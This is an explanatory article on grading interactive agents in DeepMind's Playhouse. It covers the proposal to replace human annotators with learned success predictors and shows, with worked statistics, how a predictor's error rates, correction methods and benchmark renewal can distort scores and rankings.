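# Replacing human annotators with success predictors in agent evaluation, and metric drift when benchmarks are regenerated

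## The Standardised Test Suite and the plan to automate its annotators

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions to carry out a task. It may click through a website, steer a robot arm or walk around a simulated house. Evaluating an agent means estimating how often it succeeds. If a program can look up whether the agent succeeded, a few lines of code can do the scoring. Otherwise, a person (an annotator) has to watch what the agent did and mark it as a success or a failure. Annotators are slow and cost money, and their work has to be repeated for every new agent, so researchers have tried to build success predictors, which are models that predict what an annotator would say.

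Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare agents, become outdated when agents can solve nearly everything in them or when the tasks stop resembling what people want from an agent. Someone then has to build a new version. Success predictors could reduce the work enough to make repeated renewal practical, but this risks metric drift, a change over time in what a score measures, even if its name and scale stay the same.

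DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team proposed a repeating cycle of this sort in 2022. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2022) describes the team's Standardised Test Suite (STS), in which people graded the agents. At the end of the paper, the team suggested that models might take over the grading.

### A world in which no program can keep score

The suite belongs to the Playhouse, a simulated 3D home with randomly arranged rooms full of toys and household objects. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Playhouse together with an agent called MIA. Two players each control a virtual robot that can walk, grasp things and type. One player, the setter, receives a loose prompt, such as to ask whether some object exists, looks around, and turns the prompt into a concrete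 request. The other, the solver, tries to fulfil it. Pairs of people played for almost three years of combined time and produced 778,808 different instructions. MIA learned mainly by imitating the human solvers.

The requests are as loose as ordinary talk. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an exchange between two people in which the setter has the solver put a television on a ledge and face two chairs towards it. The setter then invites the solver over to watch and asks what is on, and the solver reports seeing trees and a pond. It is hard to imagine a scoring function written in advance that could have scored that answer. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) make the same point in DeepMind's announcement of the STS. A program can work out who won a game of Go by counting stones, but nobody knows how to write one that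 checks the answer to "What are you looking at?", since the right answer depends on the speakers, the objects in view and whether somebody is joking.

The team did write programs for the simplest cases. These scripted probe tasks give the agent a templated instruction ("put the X near the Y") and check the result in the simulator. The checks were brittle. An agent that answers "cyan" or "sky blue" may be right, but the script accepts those answers only if they are on its list. A script that checks whether an object was lifted needs a minimum height, and the right height for a duck is wrong for a table. When the researchers later corrected their scoring rule for the counting task, scores changed by up to 30%. Scripts can also reward the wrong skill. The team's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that agents trained on scripted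 rewards did well on the scripted tasks but struggled with people.

The team ultimately cared about interactive evaluation, in which people play the setter live and judge whether the agent, playing the solver, succeeded. The setters behaved much as they had with human partners and did not try to trip the agent up. MIA succeeded in a little over 70% of these interactions, about three quarters of the human rate.

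Interactive evaluation has serious faults as a measure. It runs in real time and occupies one person per agent. No two sessions are alike, and people adjust to the agent they meet. Setters give weak agents easier instructions, which makes those agents look better and narrows their gap to strong ones. The kinds of request may also shift from month to month. Abramson and colleagues call this human behaviour "drift". The standard that the STS was meant to track was therefore already changing before any automation.

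### From a recording to a score

The STS keeps the setter's side of the interaction fixed. The team picked 160 situations, called scenarios, from recorded human interactions. There are ten in each of 16 categories, such as lifting things, arranging things and answering yes/no questions. To test an agent, the simulator recreates the room and replays what happened up to a chosen takeover point. The agent sees this context, receives the setter's instruction and then takes control of the solver's robot. Its behaviour from that point is called its continuation.

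Agents do not behave identically every time, so the team generates ten continuations per scenario, 1,600 for each agent. An annotator watches each continuation as a video, marks it as a success or failure, and, if it succeeds, notes when. Each agent's score is its success rate, which determines its rank. One scenario asks the solver to touch a particular candle with a pillow. In one failed continuation, the agent picks up a candle instead of the pillow, and in another it touches the cushion instead of the candle.

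This removes the problem of easier instructions, because every agent faces the same requests. It is also quicker, because the simulator can produce continuations in bulk and annotators can skip through them. However, a replayed setter cannot respond to the agent, for example by answering a clarifying question or holding out a hand. The team had used a similar replay method two years earlier in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020), and left out the prompts "hand me" and "do two things in a row" for that reason. The method also needs a simulator that can return to a recorded state, which rules out most physical robots.

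The suite's 1,600 marks are not independent, because ten continuations share each scenario. If they were, the score of an agent that succeeds half the time would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. In the extreme case, where an agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given scenario, the suite amounts to 160 independent marks and the standard error is about 4 points. Part of this uncertainty cancels when two agents are compared on the same scenarios, but not when their scores come from successive versions of the suite.

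### Measures of agreement

Researchers check a grader by comparing its marks with human marks on the same continuations. The table gives invented counts for one grader, applied to 200 continuations by a weaker agent and 200 by a stronger one.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the grader calls successes | 108 of 120 | 162 of 180 |
| Real failures that the grader calls successes | 20 of 80 | 5 of 20 |
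| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| Plain accuracy | 84% | 88.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the grader calls successes. The false positive rate is the share of real failures that it calls successes. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the grader's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, here (90% + 75%) / 2. A grader that guesses, or that calls everything a success, gets 50%. By contrast, a model that always predicted success would have had a plain accuracy of 93.27% on the instruction-following episodes between two people in the 2020 data, because annotators marked that share of them as successes.

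Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck. Write p_o for the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e for the share on which they would agree if each handed out marks at random at its own usual rate. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

For the weaker agent, people mark 60% of continuations as successes and the grader marks 64%. Chance agreement is therefore p_e = 0.60 × 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.528, and κ = (0.84 − 0.528) / 0.472 = 0.66. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. A kappa of 0.66 means that the grader and the people disagree about a third as often as they would by chance.

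The grader's error rate on successes is the same for both agents in the table, and so is its error rate on failures. Yet its plain accuracy is higher and its kappa lower for the better agent, only because that agent fails less often. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing graders partly because it avoids this dependence on the failure rate. They also object that kappa measures consistency between two sources of labels rather than accuracy against the truth. That objection has less force in the Playhouse, where there is little truth to appeal to beyond what people say. The dependence on the failure rate matters a good deal for a benchmark meant to last through several generations of agents, since kappa may fall only because the agents got better.

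Rank correlation compares orderings of whole agents. Put n agents in order by one measure and again by another, and let d be the difference between an agent's two places. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. It ignores the size of the gaps between agents. It is also forgiving at the top, where researchers usually care most: with eight agents, swapping the best two only lowers it from 1 to 0.98.

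### How well the suite tracked its standard

STS scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with interactive evaluation, compared with 0.64 for scripted probe tasks and 0.46 for log probability, which measures how well the agent predicts recorded human actions. The STS also took less than a sixth of the human hours that interactive evaluation did. This is a clear improvement over the earlier options for a research group that wants to try many agents and keep the good ones.

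The correlation of 0.81 does not settle whether the suite can separate two good agents, because the group of agents is small and varies widely in quality. In their appendix, Abramson and colleagues describe nine agents, nearly all variants of MIA with less training data, more or fewer parameters, or a changed design. One has no vision, and any sensible measure should rank a blind agent near the bottom.

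The largest of the nine agents, with 165 million parameters, was left out of the comparison because it ran too slowly to keep up with a live person. Many of the others managed only about half of real time. The team fairly presents this as a strength of the STS, which can score agents of any size because it does not depend on real-time play. Larger agents did better on both measures wherever both were available, so it was also reasonable to expect the largest to do well with people. However, the team had no interactive score to check its best agent's STS score against. If agents keep growing faster than they speed up, the newest agent will always lack that check.

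The annotators reached a balanced accuracy of about 90% on a set of reference episodes. Figures for other groups of annotators are similar. In the 2020 work, individual marks on human solvers matched the majority mark 87.6% of the time, which slightly overstates agreement because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled recordings of agents operating phones, and any two of them agreed on 88.4% of the success marks. Better agents and a more familiar setting have apparently not made success much easier to recognise.

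Average human players also fell short of full marks on the STS, succeeding on about 73% of their attempts. To find out why attempts failed, the team reviewed 100 randomly chosen human attempts that annotators had marked as failures.

| Source of the error | What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
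| Player | Could not control the robot | 2 |
| Annotator | Applied the instruction too strictly | 15 |
| Annotator | Had to judge an ambiguous case | 15 |
| Annotator | Marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

So 41 of the 100 failures had more to do with the annotator than with the player. If the sample is typical, that accounts for about 11 of the 27 percentage points between average players and a perfect score. Only a quarter of the 41 were plain mistakes. The rest depended on conventions, such as whether an off-white object counts as white, whether a row of potted plants is still a row if the plants are lying on their sides, or whether a needless chat message spoils an otherwise good performance. A model trained on these marks would learn the annotators' conventions along with their judgement. Because the sample contains only attempts marked as failures, it can reveal successes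 that annotators rejected but not failures that they let through.

### The proposal, in a weak and a strong form

To enlarge the suite without increasing the cost, the team proposed training models to replace the annotators by "predicting the success of a continuation of existing scenarios". The team could then create a new version of the STS, and the cycle would be "repeatable ad infinitum".

Read literally, the word "existing" means that a model grades only scenarios that people have already annotated. Annotators mark several agents' continuations on the first set of scenarios, and a model trained on those marks then grades new agents on the same set. The annotators move on to a fresh set, and the process repeats. The model must grade unfamiliar agents, but only on requests for which its training data included human marks. On this reading, human effort per version stays level because people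 still have to annotate each new set.

Even this modest scheme changes the mix of human and model grades in the score. If each version keeps the old scenarios and adds 160 new ones, people grade half of the second version and a quarter of the fourth, and models grade the rest.

The stronger hope is that a model could also grade new scenarios that no human has marked. The proposal as worded does not claim this, though the team plainly had something like it in mind. In the same closing passage, Abramson and colleagues write of a "straightforward path toward automating the entirety of the process", and they hope to automate the choice of scenarios as well. Evidence that a predictor does well on new agents in old scenarios would support only the weaker hope. For the stronger one, the predictor must also do well when the agent and the scenario are both new, and continue to do so from version to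 version.

As evidence, the team's 2022 announcement mentions only early experiments which suggested that automation might be possible. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* provides a fairly detailed precedent. For that work, the team trained a network to watch a video from the solver's point of view, read the instruction, and estimate the probability that an annotator would call the episode a success. The network learned only from episodes between two people, in a simpler predecessor of the Playhouse. Its balanced accuracy was 82% on held-out human episodes but only 62%, not far above guessing, on episodes by the team's best agent. Additional human raters averaged 90% across human and agent episodes.

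But when the researchers averaged the network's verdicts for each agent, the averages closely matched the success rates from human annotators, with a trend line accounting for 92% of the variation (R² = 0.923). A grader that is often wrong about single episodes can still rank agents correctly if its errors are similar across agents and the agents differ widely in performance. The agents in that comparison ranged from nearly random behaviour to human players. It is harder to know whether the same network could have separated two strong agents, which is what a mature benchmark has to do. DeepMind researchers later trained success detectors on the suite's own annotations, which allows a more direct test of the plan.

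### What could drift

Abramson and colleagues recognise the risk of metric drift, though they do not use the term. They write that they must keep monitoring the contents of the STS so that the metric fits their goals and stays strongly correlated with interactive evaluation. This requirement is in tension with the promise that the suite can be renewed indefinitely with little human effort. Checking the correlation means running interactive evaluation again, with live people, on agents fast enough to take part. Monitoring therefore adds recurring human work, but without it researchers could not tell when the score had stopped tracking interactive evaluation.

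The scenarios can drift. One of the team's ideas for choosing them automatically was to collect cases in which agents had failed. This keeps a suite difficult but skews it towards the weaknesses of the agents available at the time, so a 60% success rate on it is not comparable with 60% on a sample of ordinary requests. A later set of 162 scenarios was already skewed this way, because the team drew it from episodes in which people were told to challenge the agent.

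A success predictor's accuracy can drift even if its weights are frozen. It may be accurate on the agents it was trained on but much less accurate on later agents that move differently or fail in ways absent from its training data. Retraining it for each version of the benchmark may fix this, but it risks changing what counts as a success from one version to the next.

The people who set the standard can drift too. Setters adapt their requests to the agent they are using, and will presumably ask for more as agents improve. Annotators can become stricter or more lenient about borderline cases, which made up 30 of the 100 failures in the team's sample. If the correlation with interactive evaluation fell from 0.81 to 0.6 over several versions, we could not tell from that drop alone whether the scenarios, the grader or the people had changed.

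## How a predictor's errors change an agent's score

If a success predictor replaces the annotators, an agent's score becomes the share of its continuations that the predictor marks as successes. Some of these are real successes that the predictor recognised, and the rest are failures that it let through. Suppose the agent really succeeds in a share p of its continuations, and write TPR and FPR for the predictor's true and false positive rates. The observed success rate is then

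q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR = FPR + p·(TPR − FPR).

An agent that always fails scores the predictor's false positive rate (FPR), one that always succeeds scores its true positive rate (TPR), and all others fall in between. The predictor therefore overstates true success rates below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and understates those above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, for which this threshold is 75%.

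A long-lived benchmark will score agents on both sides of such a crossover. Suppose a predictor correctly labels 85% of successes and 85% of failures. If agents' true success rate rises from 50% to 90% over several years, their measured score rises only from 50% to 78%, even though the scenarios and the predictor have not changed.

### Equal error rates shrink the gap between agents

When the predictor has the same error rates on two agents, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is known as Youden's index, J. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a predictor that guesses at random has a J of zero and gives every agent the same expected score.

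The table applies this to two agents with true success rates of 60% and 70%. It compares human marks, treated as the truth, with two predictors. One correctly labels 85% of successes and 85% of failures, and the other 59.3% of each. These accuracy figures come from tests of detectors trained on the Standardised Test Suite's annotations. Each agent has 1,600 continuations, assumed to be independent.

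| | Human marks | 85% predictor | 59.3% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent's score | 60% | 57% | 51.9% |
| Stronger agent's score | 70% | 64% | 53.7% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The 85% predictor still separates the two agents easily. With the 59.3% predictor, the gap between their scores is about one standard error, so the weaker agent would score higher roughly one time in seven. That predictor needs about 32 times as many continuations to separate the agents as clearly as 1,600 human marks per agent would.

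A predictor's errors may be tolerable in a simulator. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, simulated a judge that gave the right answer to only 60% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and picked a wrong answer at random for the rest. The judge's scores preserved the models' ranking almost perfectly. This fits the DeepMind team's experience with its 2020 network, which was much better at averages than at single episodes.

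Correlation between a scenario's ten continuations makes an agent's score noisier. If two marks from the same scenario have a correlation of r, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + 9r. Even an r of 0.2 raises the standard error of the gap between two agents from 1.8 points to 3.0, less whatever cancels because both agents face the same scenarios. The predictor may also add correlation. If it misunderstands an instruction or does not recognise an object, it may misgrade all ten continuations. Such mistakes average out only over more scenarios, not over more continuations of the same one.

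### Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking

Suppose agent A succeeds 60% of the time and agent B 55%. The predictor recognises 85% of the successes of both. It lets through 15% of A's failures but 30% of B's, perhaps because B tends to stop close to the right object without touching it. Then

- A scores 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 57%.
- B scores 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 60%.

B now leads by about three points when it should trail by five. The two agents would tie if B's false positive rate were about 23%, so an eight-point difference in this one error rate is enough to cancel the true lead. Adding more continuations only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

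A judge that usually agrees with people can still misestimate a model's score. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the true marks in a share r of cases, its estimate of the score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction, which is 15 points at 85% agreement. Without further assumptions, agreement on each model would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order for models a couple of points apart. This is a worst case, but the same paper describes a fairly natural situation in which the order of a whole group of models reverses.

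In that situation, models answer yes/no questions and are graded against the judge's own answers. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, one model gets those 80 and five more right, and another gets the 80 and ten more right. Each additional right answer counts against the model because the judge got that question wrong. The 85% model therefore agrees with the judge on 95 questions, and the 90% model on only 90. Real models also miss some questions that the judge gets right, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on MMLU, to grade the ten best models on a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024, their order changed a great deal.

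An agent benchmark has no answer key of this kind, but it could have a similar problem. If a new agent improves by solving a task in a way the predictor has never seen, the predictor may mark the solution as a failure, and the agent would lose points.

### Correcting the score with known error rates

If we know the two error rates, we can solve the error formula for the true success rate:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

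Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For agent A, it gives (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 60%. For agent B, using the predictor's false positive rate on that agent, it gives (0.6025 − 0.30) / 0.55 = 55%. Both estimates are correct, so the agents are again ranked correctly.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from continuations that people have also marked. Lee and colleagues give the resulting variance. With n continuations graded by the predictor, and m₁ real successes and m₀ real failures in the human-marked sample, it is approximately

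[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

Dividing the variance by J² makes the method fragile. As J approaches zero, small mistakes in the estimated error rates cause large mistakes in the corrected score. At J = 0.186, the value for the 59.3% predictor, the variance grows by a factor of 29.

Even a good predictor may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues compare using human marks to estimate and correct for the predictor's errors with averaging the same marks to get the agent's score. They assume the predictor can grade an unlimited number of cases at no cost. If its error rates on successes and failures are equal, the correction beats the plain average only when the predictor is more than about 85.4% accurate, so the 85% predictor falls just short. At that threshold, the correction helps only for an agent that succeeds half the time. On Chatbot Arena,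 where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges tested makes the correction better than the plain average, though Claude Opus 4.6 comes close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini already does.

### Correcting the score with a labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human marks differently. Let the predictor grade a large number of an agent's continuations, and let people mark a small random sample of them. The estimate is

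mean prediction on the unmarked continuations + mean of (human mark − prediction) on the marked sample.

Suppose the predictor classifies 57% of the unmarked continuations as successes. In the marked sample, it classifies 58% as successes, while people mark 61% as successes. The predictor is three percentage points too low there, so the estimate adds three points to 57%, giving 60%. This estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the predictor is, as long as the marked sample is a random sample of the same agent's continuations.

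A bad predictor does make the estimate noisier, sometimes noisier than the human marks alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the predictor a weight λ:

mean human mark + λ × (mean prediction on unmarked − mean prediction on marked).

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictor. When unmarked continuations are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance of the prediction and the human mark divided by the variance of the prediction. For an agent with a 60% success rate, the best λ is about 0.69 for the 85% predictor and 0.18 for the 59.3% predictor.

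The following table gives each method's standard error for that agent, in percentage points. The agent has 1,600 independent continuations. People mark 200 of them, and 120 of those are successes.

| Method | 85% predictor | 59.3% predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 1.2, but centred on 57% | 1.2, but centred on 52% |
| 200 human marks alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.1 | 20 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
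| Prediction-powered, best λ | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than the human marks alone in both columns because it uses the marked sample only to estimate the predictor's error rates, not to estimate the agent's success rate directly. For the 85% predictor, even the uncorrected score has a smaller typical error, about 3.2 points including bias. Greiner, a veterinary epidemiologist, warned of this possibility in 2003. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts both corrections in one framework and derives the conditions under which prediction-powered estimators have strictly smaller variance in large samples.

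With very many unmarked continuations and the best weight, prediction-powered inference is worth as much as multiplying the number of human marks by

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between prediction and human mark. For yes/no marks, ρ² = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)² / (q(1 − q)). At p = 60% the factor is about 1.9 for the 85% predictor and 1.03 for the 59.3% predictor. Matching the precision of 1,600 human marks would still take about 830 marks with the better predictor and about 1,550 with the worse one.

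A predictor that matched the annotators' balanced accuracy of about 90% would reduce the number of human marks needed by a factor of 2.7 if its errors were equally common in both classes. Cutting the marks to a tenth would take about 97.5% accuracy on both classes. These savings are much smaller than the DeepMind team's proposal suggests, since it uses human marks from earlier agents and requires none from the new one.

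### When the marks come from other agents

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires the predictor's error rates to be the same for the marked sample and the agent under test, but the success rate may differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the average error to be the same, which depends on both the success rate and the error rates.

Suppose people marked only an old agent that succeeded 40% of the time, and the 85% predictor has the same error rates on old and new agents. The predictor gave the old agent 43%, three points too high. It gives a new agent with a true rate of 60% a score of 57%, and prediction-powered inference with the old marks subtracts the same three points, lowering the score to 54%. Rogan-Gladen recovers the true 60%. Lee and colleagues recommend it because a judge's human-marked sample often stays fixed while the systems under test keep changing.

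The recommendation fails if the error rates change too. If we use agent A's error rates to correct agent B's score from the earlier example, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is (0.6025 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 65%, while B's true rate is 55%. The correction nearly doubles the error and widens B's false lead over A from about three points to almost five, because dividing by J magnifies the remaining bias.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with real models in which correcting the judges' scores made the error much larger. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same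 error rates for both models, put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with 95% intervals far from zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen (0.38 and 0.53).

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++, with human marks for each model, got the direction right but overstated Gemma 3's lead, putting it at 13 to 15 points. In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied, and the estimated difference in J was compatible with zero for both judges. But correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. When agents are close, finding no clear difference in error rates is therefore only weak evidence that a shared correction will compare them correctly.

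These are answers to exam questions, and error rates on recordings of agents could be more or less stable. Some evidence suggests they vary with the task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had people and language models score customer-service agents on whether they achieved the caller's goal despite speech-recognition errors. Human scores were 12% to 27% of the models' scores in telecom conversations and 38% to 66% in retail, though the human annotators also disagreed more about this measure than about any other.

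For the suite, human marks on earlier agents therefore cannot by themselves validate a new agent's score. A new agent will usually have a different success rate, which rules out prediction-powered inference with old marks. It may also fail in new ways, which undermines Rogan-Gladen. Checking whether the error rates have changed requires human marks on the new agent, and as Fiedler notes, this offsets part of the saving that made shared error rates attractive.

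A more cautious option is to assume only that the error rates lie within some range. If B's false positive rate is between 15% and 30%, its score of 60% is consistent with a true success rate between about 55% and 65%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds bounds on a judge's error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate, and allows those rates to differ between groups of outputs. Such bounds show how uncertain the score is, but evaluators still have to justify them for agents that nobody has marked.

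### Reporting an interval

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An ordinary error bar around a predictor's score would not be enough, because it accounts for the limited number of continuations but not for the predictor's mistakes. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 graded cases, 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few success rates near the crossover point.

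Their corrected interval includes the uncertainty in the estimated error rates, and with 200 human-marked cases it contained the true value close to 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena data, it covered the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits for each of six models. But the intervals were wide, averaging 18 to 27 percentage points, so they can distinguish a strong chatbot from a weak one but can't rank chatbots of similar strength.

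Fiedler recommends that reports give the judge's error rates and J for each model, along with the size and origin of the human-marked sample. For comparisons, they should also give the difference in J with its own interval. The paper calculates intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and recalculating the result. When two models answer the same questions, both results for a question must be drawn together. For the suite, the natural unit to draw would be a scenario with all its continuations, because that would also account for the correlation between the continuations.

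### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues consider yes/no scores, with human marks on one random sample and only the judge's marks on a larger random sample. They prove that no unbiased method using these marks alone has lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The factor 1 / (1 − ρ²) is therefore a ceiling on how far any such method can stretch a few human marks.

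The paper's main theorem adds the assumption that the judge agrees with the true marks at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Under that assumption, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the human marks, however many cases it grades. This is because a strong model leaves few failures to find. If the model fails on 10% of tasks and the judge is wrong on 15%, the judge makes more mistakes than there are failures to detect.

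In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two in almost every case, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. The exception was when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a probability from the judge instead of a yes or no increased the saving a little.

The assumption compares success at grading with success at doing the task, which makes sense if the two are about equally hard. For many agent tasks, grading is easier. On the suite, annotators graded more reliably than average players did the tasks, and it is easier to see that a robot has put the wrong object on the table than to steer it to the right one. Dorner and colleagues exempt such tasks from their limit, along with tasks that offer plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. The suite could plausibly qualify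 for both exemptions. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that specially trained judges often outperform larger general models, but they also investigate whether such judges go out of date.

A predictor that is exempt from the limit does not necessarily save more work. For example, the theorem does not apply when a predictor with 85% accuracy evaluates an agent with a 60% success rate, because the predictor's accuracy exceeds the agent's success rate. A more general version of the theorem allows a saving of up to a factor of 2/ε if the predictor errs ε times as often as the agent. Here ε is 0.15/0.40, so the maximum is 5.3, but the actual saving is only a factor of 1.9. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the original theorem does apply, and the same predictor's saving falls to a factor of about 1.35. Unless predictors improve along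 with agents, they save less and less human work as a benchmark approaches saturation.

Balanced accuracy indicates the possible saving in human labels better than plain agreement does, because a predictor that calls everything a success saves none, even if it often agrees with the annotators. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A predictor with 59.3% balanced accuracy therefore cannot reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of 1.23, however its errors are divided between successes and failures.

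### A test for replacing annotators

All these calculations treat the human mark as correct, which is a problem when annotators disagree, as they often did about borderline cases in the Playhouse. The alternative annotator test avoids this problem by comparing a model with individual annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed it in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) as a yes-or-no rule for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have marked.

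The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. In an example with three annotators and 100 continuations, the model and the first annotator give different marks on 20 continuations. The other two annotators both agree with the first annotator on nine of these and with the model on five, and they split on six. Across the 100 continuations, the first annotator is ahead of the model by 4 percentage points.

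Because the model is cheaper than a human annotator, the test allows it to trail by a margin that depends on what the annotator costs: 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. A statistical test then checks whether the model's deficit is reliably smaller than the margin. In the example, the 4-point deficit is significantly less than 15, so the model "wins" against the first annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for testing several of them.

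Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six language models from 2024 on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of summary ratings, but almost all passed on a set of restaurant reviews. The original test requires the same people to mark a common set of items, which large annotation projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human marks per item, replaces one with the model's mark, and checks that disagreement among the three marks grows by no more than 10%.

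Eighteen more recent models passed this version in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. Results depended heavily on the task, so a model's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will pass on another. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where chance-corrected agreement between people is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when agreement is below 0.1. Agreement was 0.04 on the only video dataset, where people choose which of two generated videos they prefer.

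For the suite, either version of the test would need about 100 continuations with three human marks each, or about 300 marks, compared with the 1,600 that an agent needs now. But a pass applies only to the mix of continuations tested. A predictor could pass on a pool of older agents and still mark 15% of one new agent's failures as successes and 30% of another's, which is enough to reverse their ranking. Repeating the test on a random sample of each new agent's continuations would be safer. The same human marks could also be used to correct that agent's score by prediction-powered inference.

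## Tests of success detectors trained on the suite's own annotations

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of DeepMind's 2022 proposal to replace the annotators. Du and colleagues trained a success predictor on human marks from the Standardised Test Suite. It reached 85.0% balanced accuracy on new agents doing tasks from its training data, and 59.3% when the agents and the tasks were both new. Both figures in the previous section refer to this model.

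### Turning marks into yes/no questions

The training data consisted of 546,887 trajectories, collected between September 2021 and April 2022 from the suite and from other human interactions in the Playhouse. Du and colleagues used only movement tasks, which require the solver to walk around and handle objects. When annotators disagreed about a trajectory, they used the majority's judgment as the label.

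The researchers started from Flamingo, a vision-language model that DeepMind had trained on a large collection of images, video and text. They turned grading into question answering, in which the model receives a short clip and answers yes or no to a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" To match the clips in Flamingo's original training, they cut each trajectory into pieces of about seven seconds and kept eight frames of each. The correct answer is yes if the task is complete by the end of the clip. They then fine-tuned the vision layers of the 3-billion-parameter version and left its language layers unchanged.

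A trajectory counts as a success if the model outputs "yes" for any of its clips. This rule makes false positives more likely in longer trajectories. The training trajectories average 2.6 clips. If the model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each clip, it would pass about 14% of failed trajectories with three clips and 26% of those with six. A later version of the suite with longer tasks could therefore inflate scores even if the detector didn't change.

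The rule also differs from the annotators' instructions. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, annotators mark a failure if the agent fails before it succeeds. An agent that touches the wrong candle and then, ten seconds later, the right one should therefore be marked as a failure. A model that grades each clip separately can't apply that instruction.

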